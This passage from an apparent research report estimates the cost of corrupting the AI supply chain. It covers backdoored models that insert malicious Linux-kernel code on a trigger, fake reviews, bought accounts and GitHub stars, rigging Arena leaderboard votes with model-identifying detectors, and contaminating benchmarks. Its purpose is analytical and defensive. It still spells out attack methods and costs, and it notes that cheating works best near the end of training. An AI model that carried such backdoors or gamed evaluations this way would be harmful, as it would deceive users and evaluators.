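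The price is plausible, since other people have done similar work with little computing power. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that behaved normally until someone asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They then inserted malicious code every time. One person set up the whole experiment, and each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours to train on a single GPU. At an assumed three dollars an hour, training each model would cost between 70 cents and about ten dollars. Antipov also mentions that an earlier model by David Kaplan, a security researcher at Origin, secretly emailed out data when it worked on drug development.

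Ten examples are enough here because the attacker trains the model and so includes every one of them. The 100 dollars buys a corrupted model, which is more than the 60 dollars of expired domains buys, but the model is useless to the attacker until somebody else runs it. Antipov's account of the experiment describes no attempt to persuade anyone to run it. Her employer, Semgrep, wrote the same month in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models.

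The security blog flyingpenguin replied in *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* that an altered model is a new file with a new hash, so people who insist on the original release are unaffected. This is right, so the attacker must either break into the original publisher's account or persuade people to use an unfamiliar copy. But this protects only people who check where their model came from.

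The two also disagree about whether a user could detect the change. Semgrep argues that nobody can reliably find a backdoor by examining a model's weights. flyingpenguin points to detectors from Anthropic that separated good from bad behaviour almost perfectly by reading a model's internal activity. But Anthropic had planted those backdoors itself, so it could check the detectors against known cases. Semgrep's caution seems better founded for now, because someone who downloads a model from a stranger doesn't know which trigger to try.

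The best evidence on whether people download tampered models comes from ordinary malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, attackers used the end of the model file to hide a program for taking over Windows computers. They later changed the template that formats each conversation so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program. The malicious behaviour did not come from training, so the case does not show that anyone has distributed a model with a trained backdoor.

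The models average about 490 downloads each. If an altered model that cost 100 dollars to make attracted as many, each download would cost the attacker about 20 cents. Despite the headline, not every download means a victim, because automated programs also fetch files and many people never run what they download. The 20 cents also excludes whatever the attacker spends to make an unknown model look trustworthy, for example by buying fake downloads and stars.

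## Market prices for fake reviews, accounts and popularity signals

Like the publisher of an altered model, sellers of ordinary goods need strangers to trust them, and some buy reviews, accounts or signs of popularity for that purpose. The markets for these have operated for years, so researchers can observe their prices and check estimates from simulations against them.

### What Amazon sellers pay for a five-star review

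He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day between March and October 2020, they found about 23 such groups, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked posts from these groups at random and traced them to products on Amazon. The researchers then followed the ratings, reviews and sales of about 1,500 products.

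A recruited reviewer buys the product at full price, waits about ten days, posts a five-star review and gets a refund through PayPal. Because the reviewer did buy the product, Amazon labels the review as a verified purchase. Sellers accept only people in the United States who have a history of reviews. For about 15 percent of the products, sellers also offered a commission on top of the refund, which averaged $6.24. Most of the cost is therefore the product, at a median price of $24.

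The seller recovers part of this money, because Amazon passes on the purchase price minus its own fee. The researchers write the full cost of one review as

cost = P × (1 − λ + τ + F + c) + commission

P is the product's price and λ is the seller's profit margin before fees, so P × (1 − λ) is the cost of making the item that the reviewer keeps. The other terms are sales tax (τ, 6.56 percent on average), PayPal's fee (F, 2.9 percent) and Amazon's fee (c, usually 8 or 15 percent). If a $25 product costs $15 to make and Amazon takes 8 percent, a fake review costs about $19, and the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to recover it. If the same product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews therefore suit goods that are cheap to make for their price. They are much less attractive for attacking a competitor, because the attacker pays the competitor's full price and gets none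 of it back.

In the first two weeks of a fake review campaign, a product's average weekly rating rose by about 0.11 stars, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising during this period, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the reviews.

To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a mass deletion that Amazon carried out in mid-March 2020. Sellers of 74 products had the bad luck to start recruiting at about that time, and their review counts barely grew. Relative to those products, the others ended up with a sales rank about 31 percent lower, and a lower rank means more sales. (The paper gives the gap as 45.5 percent, which is how much higher the unlucky products' rank was.)

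Average ratings returned to their old level within two to four weeks of the start of a campaign, and sales fell once the seller stopped recruiting reviewers. One-star reviews then became more common. Two months after recruiting ended, they made up more than 20 percent of ratings for products that had been on Amazon for under 60 days when their sellers began buying reviews. Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of reviews on the products in the study, but half of the deleted reviews stayed up for at least 53 days.

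These costs exclude finding reviewers, which can require paid advertising. In *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services*, a 2021 interview study, 75 percent of the paid reviewers said they had entered the business through targeted Facebook advertisements.

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) used the same sample of about 1,500 products to estimate the effect of fake reviews on the whole marketplace. The median seller who bought fake reviews could charge 23 cents more, while the median honest seller charged 6 cents less. Consumers lost a net 24 cents or so, about 1 percent of the median purchase price. The study also found that Amazon would lose a little revenue if it eliminated fake reviews, so it has a weak incentive to make them more expensive, even though it is the company best placed to do so. Neither study gives a current price, because the data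 are from 2019 and 2020.

The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, has since banned buying and selling fake reviews and fake indicators of social media influence in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The rule took effect on 21 October 2024, with fines of up to $51,744 per violation (Alston & Bird, 2024). The maximum has since risen to $53,088, according to Everything-PR News' *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). If a review costs $27, a 1 in 2,000 chance of the maximum fine would roughly double its expected cost. The real chance may be much lower for many sellers, because the FTC has less power to collect fines in China. Sherry He's team found trademark records for the sellers of about 70 percent of the products, and 84 percent of those products came from sellers in China.

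### Why a fake account costs eight cents or five dollars

Most online platforms ask new users to enter a code sent by text message, which ties each account to a real phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the price of a verification each day for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

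The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* explains how the index works. The researchers identified 17 vendors and selected the ten with the most web traffic. They calculate the index from four of these at a time and keep the others in reserve. They also record how many verifications each vendor has in stock. The table shows average prices from July 2024 to July 2025.

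| Country of the phone number | Average price | Platform, all countries | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

Prices differ between countries mainly because vendors' costs differ. SIM cards are expensive in Japan and Australia, where buying one requires photo identification. Vendors can use one card to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so they recover its cost on the verifications most in demand and sell the rest for very little.

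Prices vary by platform, partly because some platforms screen new users more strictly. According to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), a US phone number costs about $3 for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X. Demand also affects prices. WhatsApp and Telegram display a user's phone number, so someone trying to influence an election needs local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another without most readers noticing.

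Buyers who choose a low advertised price may get a code that doesn't work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 percent with another. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap but carry data that many platforms recognise, while a number on a physical SIM looks like an ordinary customer's. A verified account may still not last, and WhatsApp told Reuters that it also uses technical and behavioural signals to find fraud. One of the four vendors, SMSPVA, rejected the researchers' description of it as a "gray market" operator and said it follows all applicable regulations.

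The index can also be used to judge regulation by its effect on price. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards used in this trade. If enforcement works, the price of a British number should rise from ten cents.

### Fake stars and inflated downloads

GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, lets users star projects, and many developers treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists merchants who were selling stars in July 2024 for 10 cents to two dollars each. Most set a minimum order of 50 or 100 stars.

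The researchers did not buy any stars, because that would have funded the merchants. They wrote a program called StarScout and ran it on public records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. It looks for two patterns:

- *Low activity*: an account stars one project, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
- *Lockstep*: a group of at least 50 accounts stars at least ten of the same projects, with at least half of the group starring each project within 30 days.

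StarScout flagged six million stars. Genuine users can match either pattern by chance, and merchants' accounts sometimes star famous projects as cover. The researchers therefore counted a project as having run a campaign only if suspected fakes made up more than 10 percent of its total stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up most of its new stars. This left 18,617 projects with 3.81 million suspected fake stars, or about 205 each. At the merchants' prices, a campaign of that size would have cost between $20 and $410, although some projects get fake stars through exchanges or gifts.

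No public record shows which stars are fake, so the researchers checked their results indirectly. StarScout detected 81 percent of the projects in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90 percent of the projects it had linked to fake-star campaigns were gone from GitHub, compared with 5 percent of a random sample. These results are good evidence about the projects as a group, but they cannot prove that a particular project bought stars.

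Most of the deleted projects had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools, and were probably disguised malware. Among those still online, AI was the largest category after spam and phishing, making up 16.6 percent of the projects the researchers classified. Many of the AI projects accompanied academic papers or start-ups' products.

Fake stars did little to attract real ones. A 1 percent increase in fake stars went with 0.07 percent more genuine stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of a similar increase in genuine stars. After two months the relationship turned slightly negative. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects reached GitHub's trending page for the five programming languages checked. Fake stars therefore seem better suited to deceiving a few people for a few days, which is all a malware distributor needs, than to building a lasting audience.

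There is less evidence about downloads on Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, explains that automated software tests, bots and repeated requests inflate download counts, especially for small models. Someone could presumably do the same on purpose at little cost, but the report doesn't mention anyone selling downloads or give a price.

An attacker might also copy other features of popular models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found that documentation was the most consistent difference between popular and unpopular ones. When popularity was measured by downloads, a program using features such as documentation length ranked a popular model above an unpopular one about 86 percent of the time. Documentation costs almost nothing to generate, but the study doesn't show that longer documentation attracts users. Developers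 may write more about models that people already use.

### The bill for 1,000 reviews and 1,000 accounts

The review figures below use the median price of $24, an 8 percent Amazon fee and an assumed profit margin of 40 percent. Spreading the average commission over all reviews adds 94 cents to each. Paying 1,000 reviewers costs about $27,200. A seller promoting its own product gets $22,100 back from Amazon but gives away goods that cost $14,400 to make, so its net cost is $19,500.

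| Purchase of 1,000 | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the buyer's own product | $19.50 | $19,500 |
| Reviews of someone else's product | $27.20 | $27,200 |
| Verifications with UK numbers | $0.10 | $100 |
| Verifications with US numbers | $0.26 | $260 |
| Working US accounts, if 21% of attempts succeed | $1.24 | $1,240 |
| Verifications with Japanese numbers | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| GitHub stars | $0.10 to $2.00 | $100 to $2,000 |

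The fifth row assumes that the vendor charges for failed attempts. It also applies the lowest success rate, from tests on Facebook, to the average US price across all platforms.

A review of someone else's product costs more than 200 times as much as the 12-cent phone verification for an Amazon account. The difference of more than $20 per review pays for the required purchase and for a reviewer whose account already has a history. A new account has neither a purchase nor a history, so an attacker could not get the same result by buying 1,000 verifications for $120.

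### How these purchases reach AI systems

The best-documented effect of fake reviews on an automated system is on Amazon's search ranking. Sherry He's team found that products moved up by about a third in search results after their sellers began recruiting people to write fake reviews, and largely kept their new positions for two months after the recruiting stopped. The sellers also advertised more and lowered their prices, which may have contributed to the rise.

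Fake reviews have probably also entered the data used to train language classifiers. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) acknowledges that some of the Amazon reviews it used as truthful examples, when training programs to recognise fakes, may have been deceptive. A program trained on such data learns to treat some paid reviews as genuine. Developers who train recommendation or sentiment models on star ratings and review text would presumably face the same problem, though none of these studies measures how purchased reviews change such a model.

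A dataset copied soon after a fake-review campaign would keep many of the reviews that Amazon later deletes, much as a Wikipedia dump keeps an edit that editors later revert. The watchdog Truth in Advertising describes a company whose rating on the review site Trustpilot fell from 4.5 to 1.3 stars after thousands of its reviews disappeared. A copy of the page made before then would have kept the higher rating.

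Paid reviews could also reach language models through web crawls. This is also an inference, because Graf and colleagues tested planted comments rather than purchased reviews. But a review is a claim about a brand in ordinary prose, and that kind of text survived rewriting best in their tests.

The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, or roughly five cents each. Blog comments may have a different price, but this falls between the one-cent and ten-cent prices assumed for them earlier, which suggests that range was reasonable. At five cents each, posting the 6,300 comments needed for 250 to survive filtering would cost about $315, and matching the amount of text in 250 full documents would cost about $10,500.

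An attacker can use accounts to post, rate or vote, and most of the comment sections that Graf and colleagues checked required one. The sale of accounts is well documented, but it is not known whether anyone has bought them specifically to influence an AI model's training. The price of an account is also part of the cost of rigging a voting leaderboard, though it depends on what the site requires of voters.

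Stars and downloads help people filter software projects. Developers use stars to choose code, and Hao He's team cites studies in which researchers select projects the same way. Socket, a security company that worked with the team, issued warnings about projects with suspected fake stars for 283 of two million customer software inventories. The warnings show that companies use such projects, but not that the stars persuaded them to. Fake stars could also bring poisoned code into a model's training data, but this is an inference. It would require the model's developer to select code by popularity and the planted code to pass every other check.

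*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) notes that Hugging Face users can sort models by downloads or likes. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) also used downloads to select models. It collected data on 555,755 model repositories and analysed the 4,023 with the most downloads, less than 1 percent of the total. An attacker who inflated a model's downloads would make it easier for both users and security researchers to find. A malicious model with few downloads would escape such a scan, but its owner would need another way to attract users.

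## Rigging votes on model leaderboards

Many buyers also choose models by their rank on voting leaderboards, where an attacker can cast votes instead of buying stars or downloads. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in April 2025, according to *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家. At one research team's prices, moving a model from fifth place to first on Arena costs from $440 to about $453,000, depending on what the site requires before it counts a vote.

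### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (updated November 2026). LMArena says that votes cast after the names appear do not count toward the official ranking.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula developers use to train reward models from preference labels. Each language model has a single score, and the gap between two scores determines how often one model beats the other. The software picks the scores that make the recorded votes as likely as possible.

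Suppose A has won 60 of its 100 battles against B. The formula gives A a 60 percent chance of winning when its score is higher than B's by ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41. Leaderboards usually stretch the scale so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, which makes A's lead about 70 points. If an attacker adds 20 votes for B, the two models are tied at 60 wins each, and one more vote puts B in first place.

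If 10,000 genuine votes were split 6,000 to 4,000, the attacker would need 2,001 votes. If the split were 5,100 to 4,900, 201 would be enough. The number of votes needed therefore rises with the number of genuine votes and with the gap between the models' shares of the vote.

On a leaderboard with many models, the software fits all the scores at once, so a vote can affect models that weren't in the battle. For example, model B may rank just above a target model mainly because B often beats model C. If an attacker rigs votes so that C loses to other models, C's score falls and B's wins over C count for less. B can then drop below the target even though no rigged vote involved either of them.

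### Recognising the models and counting the votes

To vote for a particular model, an attacker has to recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested how hard this is with 22 models. Most models reveal their family name when asked, but the platform already discarded votes on answers that named a model. The researchers therefore trained simple programs to recognise each model from the words in its answers. With the best choice of prompts, the programs were right more than 95 percent of the time for most models. Half the answers in these tests came from the target model, a far larger share than in real voting.

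The team, which included the platform's developers, then simulated an attack on an offline copy of the leaderboard with 1.67 million real votes. The simulated attacker voted for or against the target whenever a detector with 95 percent accuracy recognised it, and otherwise left without voting. The researchers counted every prompt as an interaction, whether or not the attacker voted.

| Model | Votes it already had | Change in rank | Rigged votes | Interactions |
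|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14,514 | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 77,509 | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker spends most of the effort waiting for the target model to appear. Any one of 129 models appears in only about 1.5 percent of battles, so the attacker needs about 65 interactions for each vote on the target.

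The vote counts may be too low. If the detector wrongly recognised the target in 5 percent of the other battles, the attacker moving Claude to first place would also cast about 10,000 misdirected votes. The figure of 3,127 seems to leave these out, since it is close to the number of battles in which Claude would appear by chance. The cost estimate is unaffected because it depends on the number of interactions.

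### From 440 dollars to 453,000

Huang and colleagues calculate the cost of an attack as

total cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + detector cost

The number of accounts needed is the number of actions divided by the most that one account can perform before the site blocks it, rounded up. Without defences, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing, so the attacker spends nearly all the money on the detector.

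To train a detector for one prompt, the researchers collected 50 answers from each model, at up to 512 tokens per answer. At the highest prices they paid, the 50 answers cost 12.8 cents from a proprietary model and 4.6 cents from an open one. For ten proprietary and 20 open models, the total is about $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts. An attacker who could reuse a few good prompts would spend less.

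The attack is cheap because the attacker can reuse prompts, so the researchers suggest ignoring votes on previously used prompts or giving them less weight. The attacker would then have to train a new detector for every interaction. Moving Claude from fifth to first would take 206,000 interactions at $2.20 each, or about $453,000.

The table compares this rule with two other defences. It uses invented prices of one dollar per account and one cent per solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block bots), and assumes each account can make 50 interactions.

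| Defence | Accounts | Actions | Detector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $440 | $440 |
| CAPTCHA for every interaction | $0 | $2,060 | $440 | $2,500 |
| Login, with 50 interactions per account | $4,120 | $0 | $440 | $4,560 |
| New prompt for every interaction | $0 | $453,200 | $0 | $453,200 |
| All three | $4,120 | $455,260 | $0 | $459,380 |

Phone verification sells for between eight cents and about five dollars per account, so the 4,120 accounts would cost between $330 and $20,000. New prompts would still make up most of the total cost.

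But the rule does little against a provider promoting its own model. The provider can watermark its model's text with a hidden statistical pattern that only it knows how to find. It can then recognise the model's answer to any prompt without training a detector. With all three defences in place, the watermark would cut this attacker's cost from about $459,000 to about $6,200.

An outsider may not need a new detector for every prompt either. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues trained a single detector on answers from 25 models to 4,000 prompts each. It identified the right model 79 percent of the time on prompts outside its training data, and simulated attacks that relied on it still worked. At 512 tokens per answer and the highest price Huang's team paid, the training data would cost about $256. A single detector makes more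 mistakes than a separate one for each prompt, so the attacker would need more interactions, and it would have to be trained on any new models. Even so, $453,000 looks like the price of one inefficient way around the rule, and the cheapest way might cost only thousands of dollars.

### Votes on unrelated models

Min and colleagues also reduced the number of interactions needed. Their attacker identifies both models in every battle and casts whichever vote most helps the target, even when the target is absent. In their simulations, hundreds of votes could be enough to raise a model's rank. They count every battle as a vote, so their figure should be compared with Huang's count of interactions, which was at least 9,000 to move a model one place. At $2.20 per new prompt, 500 votes would cost $1,100.

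Larger moves took many more votes. In the main experiments, the attacker cast 20,000 votes and always knew which models were competing. Using every battle raised six targets by about ten places on average, while voting only on battles with the target raised them by about four. Even when the target never appeared, it rose five or six places. The targets were mostly older or smaller models in the lower half of the ranking, where an attacker has fewer genuine votes to overcome.

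The researchers then ran a more realistic test with 25 models, about 23,000 genuine votes and a program that sometimes misidentified the models. On average, one of their two methods raised the target model by about five places and the other by about three. An attacker who recognised the target perfectly but voted only in its battles gained fewer than two.

An attacker who can choose the battles could need even fewer votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, calculated which votes most affect a ranking. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, adding nine votes or reversing three existing ones changed which model ranked first. But visitors to Arena cannot choose which models they see. There are 2,016 possible pairs of 64 models, so an attacker who had to cast all nine votes on the same pair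 would need about 18,000 random battles.

The number of changes an attacker needs also depends on what counts as overtaking. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the challenger's lead to exceed the statistical uncertainty in both scores, the attacker needed about 13 times as many changes on average. Readers who ignore leads smaller than that are therefore much harder to fool than readers who look only at the order.

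### Adding models and choosing prompts

An attacker can also change a ranking without casting a dishonest vote. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three strategies on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models: strategic voting and strategic nomination, which come from election theory, and strategic prompting, which is specific to language models. The paper starts from a proof that Bradley-Terry ranks candidates in the same order as the Borda count, an election method that gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter places below it. Political scientists have documented parties in Kiribati exploiting the Borda count by voting strategically and nominating extra candidates.

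| Strategy | What the attacker adds | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting, best vote calculated each time | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic voting, simple rule | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Up to 10 copies of another model | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Up to 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places |

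In strategic voting, the attacker casts dishonest votes on any pair of models, much as Min's team did. Moving a model up two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2 percent of the total. These results assume that the attacker knows which models are competing. In a separate test, Fleisig's team identified open-weight models with more than 80 percent precision, but proprietary ones with only about 40 to 50 percent. That is well below the accuracy Huang's team achieved, partly because Fleisig's team worked from existing conversations and could not choose the prompts.

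In strategic nomination, the attacker enters copies of a model that the target model beats unusually often but its rivals do not. This works because people's preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If they did, the copies would make no difference on average, because the formula already accounts for weak opponents. One model rose from 19th to fourth, but most gains were between one and seven places.

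This strategy would be harder to carry out than to simulate. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires each listed model to be publicly available and to collect at least 1,000 votes. Other users would supply the votes for free, but ten nearly identical entries would stand out.

In strategic prompting, the attacker asks questions in an area where the target model does well and votes honestly for the better answer, without needing to identify the models. For example, Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th when the researchers added battles in Hungarian. Some models moved in the rankings after as few as 500 extra prompts. A site could notice a surge of Hungarian prompts, but choosing prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics worked almost as well and would be harder to spot.

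The largest gain for any model, 45 places, came from combining nomination and prompting, without strategic voting. Only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places.

Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, about 50 times as many as the test data. Fleisig and colleagues found that the effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes, so 2,000 rigged votes would become about 100,000, and 500 prompts would become about 25,000. Arena's separate rankings for tasks such as coding and search have about as many votes as the test data, so the original figures apply better there.

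### How well the defences held up

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) describe a small live test from October 2024 in which a program got past the platform's bot detection, sent 100 prompts and voted on the answers. It voted "tie" every time to avoid influencing the ranking. At the time, the platform used two commercial bot-detection services, limited the number of daily votes from each internet address and compared users' votes with past patterns. The program was able to submit votes, but the platform may have discarded some of them later.

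A fifth of the answers in that test came from a family of models that its developer released two days later. The site showed new models more often to collect votes on them quickly, which also reduces the number of battles an attacker must go through to vote on one.

Huang's team told the platform about their attack in August 2024 and worked with it on defences. Their paper reports that the platform was adding logins and another CAPTCHA service to its existing protections. In a statement included in the paper, the platform said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because careful attackers can look like ordinary voters.

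The researchers demonstrated this with a test that flags an account if an ordinary user would be sufficiently unlikely to cast the same votes. The test caught attackers who voted at random in battles that didn't include their target model, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those battles. Publishing slightly altered scores exposed these attackers too, because their votes matched the altered ranking. Larger alterations caught more of them but made the published ranking less accurate.

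A detection test can be useful even if it misses some attackers. If it reliably flags an account after 50 suspicious votes, the attacker has to replace the account before then, which raises the cost of the attack. Detection therefore works best when new accounts are expensive.

Min and colleagues tried a filter that discards individual votes contradicting the models' past results. At the filter's strictest setting, their attacker still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without it. The filter also discards honest votes for a weaker model when it gives the better answer.

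Changing the scoring formula had mixed results against strategic nomination. Fleisig's team used a formula that gave more weight to wins by models that beat many others, similar to a version of the Borda count that Nauru uses in its elections. The largest possible gain fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

Instead of trying to stop forged votes, Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, calculate how many it would take to make a ranking claim wrong. They imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets a fixed share of it on model A in every battle with B. If A is no better than B, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. One forged vote can multiply the gambler's money only by a known amount, so the number of forged votes that the claim can withstand is

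ln(money ÷ 20) ÷ ln(largest gain from one vote)

rounded down. If the gambler has $20,000 and one win adds 10 percent, the claim that A is better can withstand 72 forged votes. When A wins 60 percent of battles, this number grows toward one forged vote for every five genuine ones, which is the same ratio as in the example with 100 battles.

In Khosravi and Huo's analysis of 1.8 million real Arena votes, the ranking of clearly separated models could withstand 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, while that of the closest of the four pairs shown could withstand about 200. When they tested all pairs together, the data could not establish whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better, even with no forged votes. In simulated attacks on three pairs, ordinary confidence intervals supported a false order 40 percent of the time with 100 forged votes and every time with 400. Khosravi and Huo's method was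 wrong about 1 percent of the time in both cases.

The calculation uses only direct battles between the two models, so votes on unrelated models cannot affect it. It does not make forging a vote more expensive, but readers can use it to see which differences in rank an attacker could easily have produced.

### Arena's rules and scores in 2026

In its April 2026 policy, Arena explains how it selects and scores models but does not mention bot detection, logins or limits on voting. Its home page offers free accounts, but Arena does not say there whether voting requires one. Keeping the details of its defences private may make them harder to evade, but it also prevents outsiders from putting current numbers into the cost formula.

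Under its policy, Arena usually selects public models with equal probability, but it may show new and leading ones more often. It corrects the scores for this, but an attacker targeting one of those models still has a shorter wait for it to appear. The site also keeps a public list of retired models, which is useful because retiring a model can change other models' ranks without any attack. In the 57,477-vote dataset, removing the most influential model and its battles changed the positions of 28 others.

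The leading models now have very similar scores. In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 from 72,099, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A two-point lead means the higher-scoring model beats the other 50.3 percent of the time. The 12th model was only 18 points behind the leader.

By a rough calculation, an attacker could erase Fable's two-point lead over Opus with about 415 votes for Opus or 157 against Fable. The calculation assumes that each model wins about half its battles, in which case one extra win or loss moves the score of a model with n votes by about 347 ÷ n points. Both models probably win more than half, and the calculation ignores Arena's adjustments to the scores, so the real numbers will differ somewhat. The margins of error were five points for Fable and four for Opus, so their order already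 meant little. Arena shows these margins and a range of possible ranks beside each score, but a headline about the top model may leave them out.

Some smaller leaderboards publish stricter rules. TTS Arena's *Voting* describes a site for comparing computer-generated speech. Voters must sign in with a Hugging Face account at least 30 days old and cannot skip a comparison, and only unaltered prompts from the site's own collection count toward the ranking. This last rule prevents strategic prompting, but an attacker who knew the collection could prepare for it once and reuse the work. Requiring new prompts makes preparation harder but leaves the attacker free to choose the subject.

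## Contaminating benchmarks and selecting favourable scores

A developer can raise its own model's score without rigging any votes, because it chooses the training data and decides which results to publish. It can train on the test, deliberately or without noticing that the questions are in its data, or make many attempts and publish only the best one. An outsider can also inflate scores by posting a test's answers where crawlers will copy them.

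### Posting answers for crawlers to find

An outsider who posts test answers faces the same costs as anyone else who plants text on the web. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used multiple-choice questions averaging about 50 tokens, roughly the length of the comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation. If 4 percent of comments reach the training data, an outsider would have to post 50,000 of them to get four copies of each of 500 questions into the data. At five cents a comment, that would cost $2,500, and 144 copies of each question would cost about $90,000.

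The outsider would get little for this money. Every developer who uses the crawl would receive the same answers, so the attack could not give one model an advantage over its rivals. It would mainly suit someone who wanted to make the benchmark useless. Developers also search their data for exact copies of well-known tests, and software that removes duplicates would discard many identical comments.

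There is little sign that anyone has contaminated benchmarks on a large scale. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) searched 55 billion tokens of web text for 13-word sequences from benchmark questions. Only 2 to 3 percent of the questions had a match. Most matches were on pages the questions came from, such as WikiHow articles, rather than in lists of answers. The study also found no detectable rise in a 4-billion-parameter model's preference for the correct answers after the benchmarks' release. The sample was too small to rule out contamination elsewhere.

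### How much each copy raises a score

A developer can also put benchmark questions directly into the training data. Bordt and colleagues measured the effect by adding questions from seven benchmarks to the training data of small models and holding other questions back for comparison. The table shows how many percentage points higher models trained on 20 tokens per parameter scored on the added questions than on those held back.

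| Model size (parameters) | Score on unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | +5.9 | +14.7 | +54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | +11.0 | +25.2 | +50.8 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | +15.6 | +32.1 | +46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | +15.6 | +30.3 | +43.3 |

In the largest model, each of the first four copies added almost four points on average. Each copy after the twelfth added about a tenth of a point, because the model was already answering most of the questions correctly.

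Training on more clean data can erase these gains. When the researchers trained the smallest model on 15 times the usual amount of text, 12 copies of each question no longer made a measurable difference. They also gave four copies of several benchmarks to a partly trained open model, OLMo-7B, and its scores rose by 17 points on average. Continuing its ordinary training for 13 percent of the time remaining removed 87 percent of the gain.

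*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Four copies of the test added about one point to the score, and 144 copies added 19. Contamination during pretraining therefore takes more copies as the training set grows, unlike the gibberish backdoor, which took about 250 documents regardless of the amount of clean data. Many commercial models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so a few stray copies early in pretraining probably add little to their scores. A developer who wanted to cheat would do better to add the test near the end of training.

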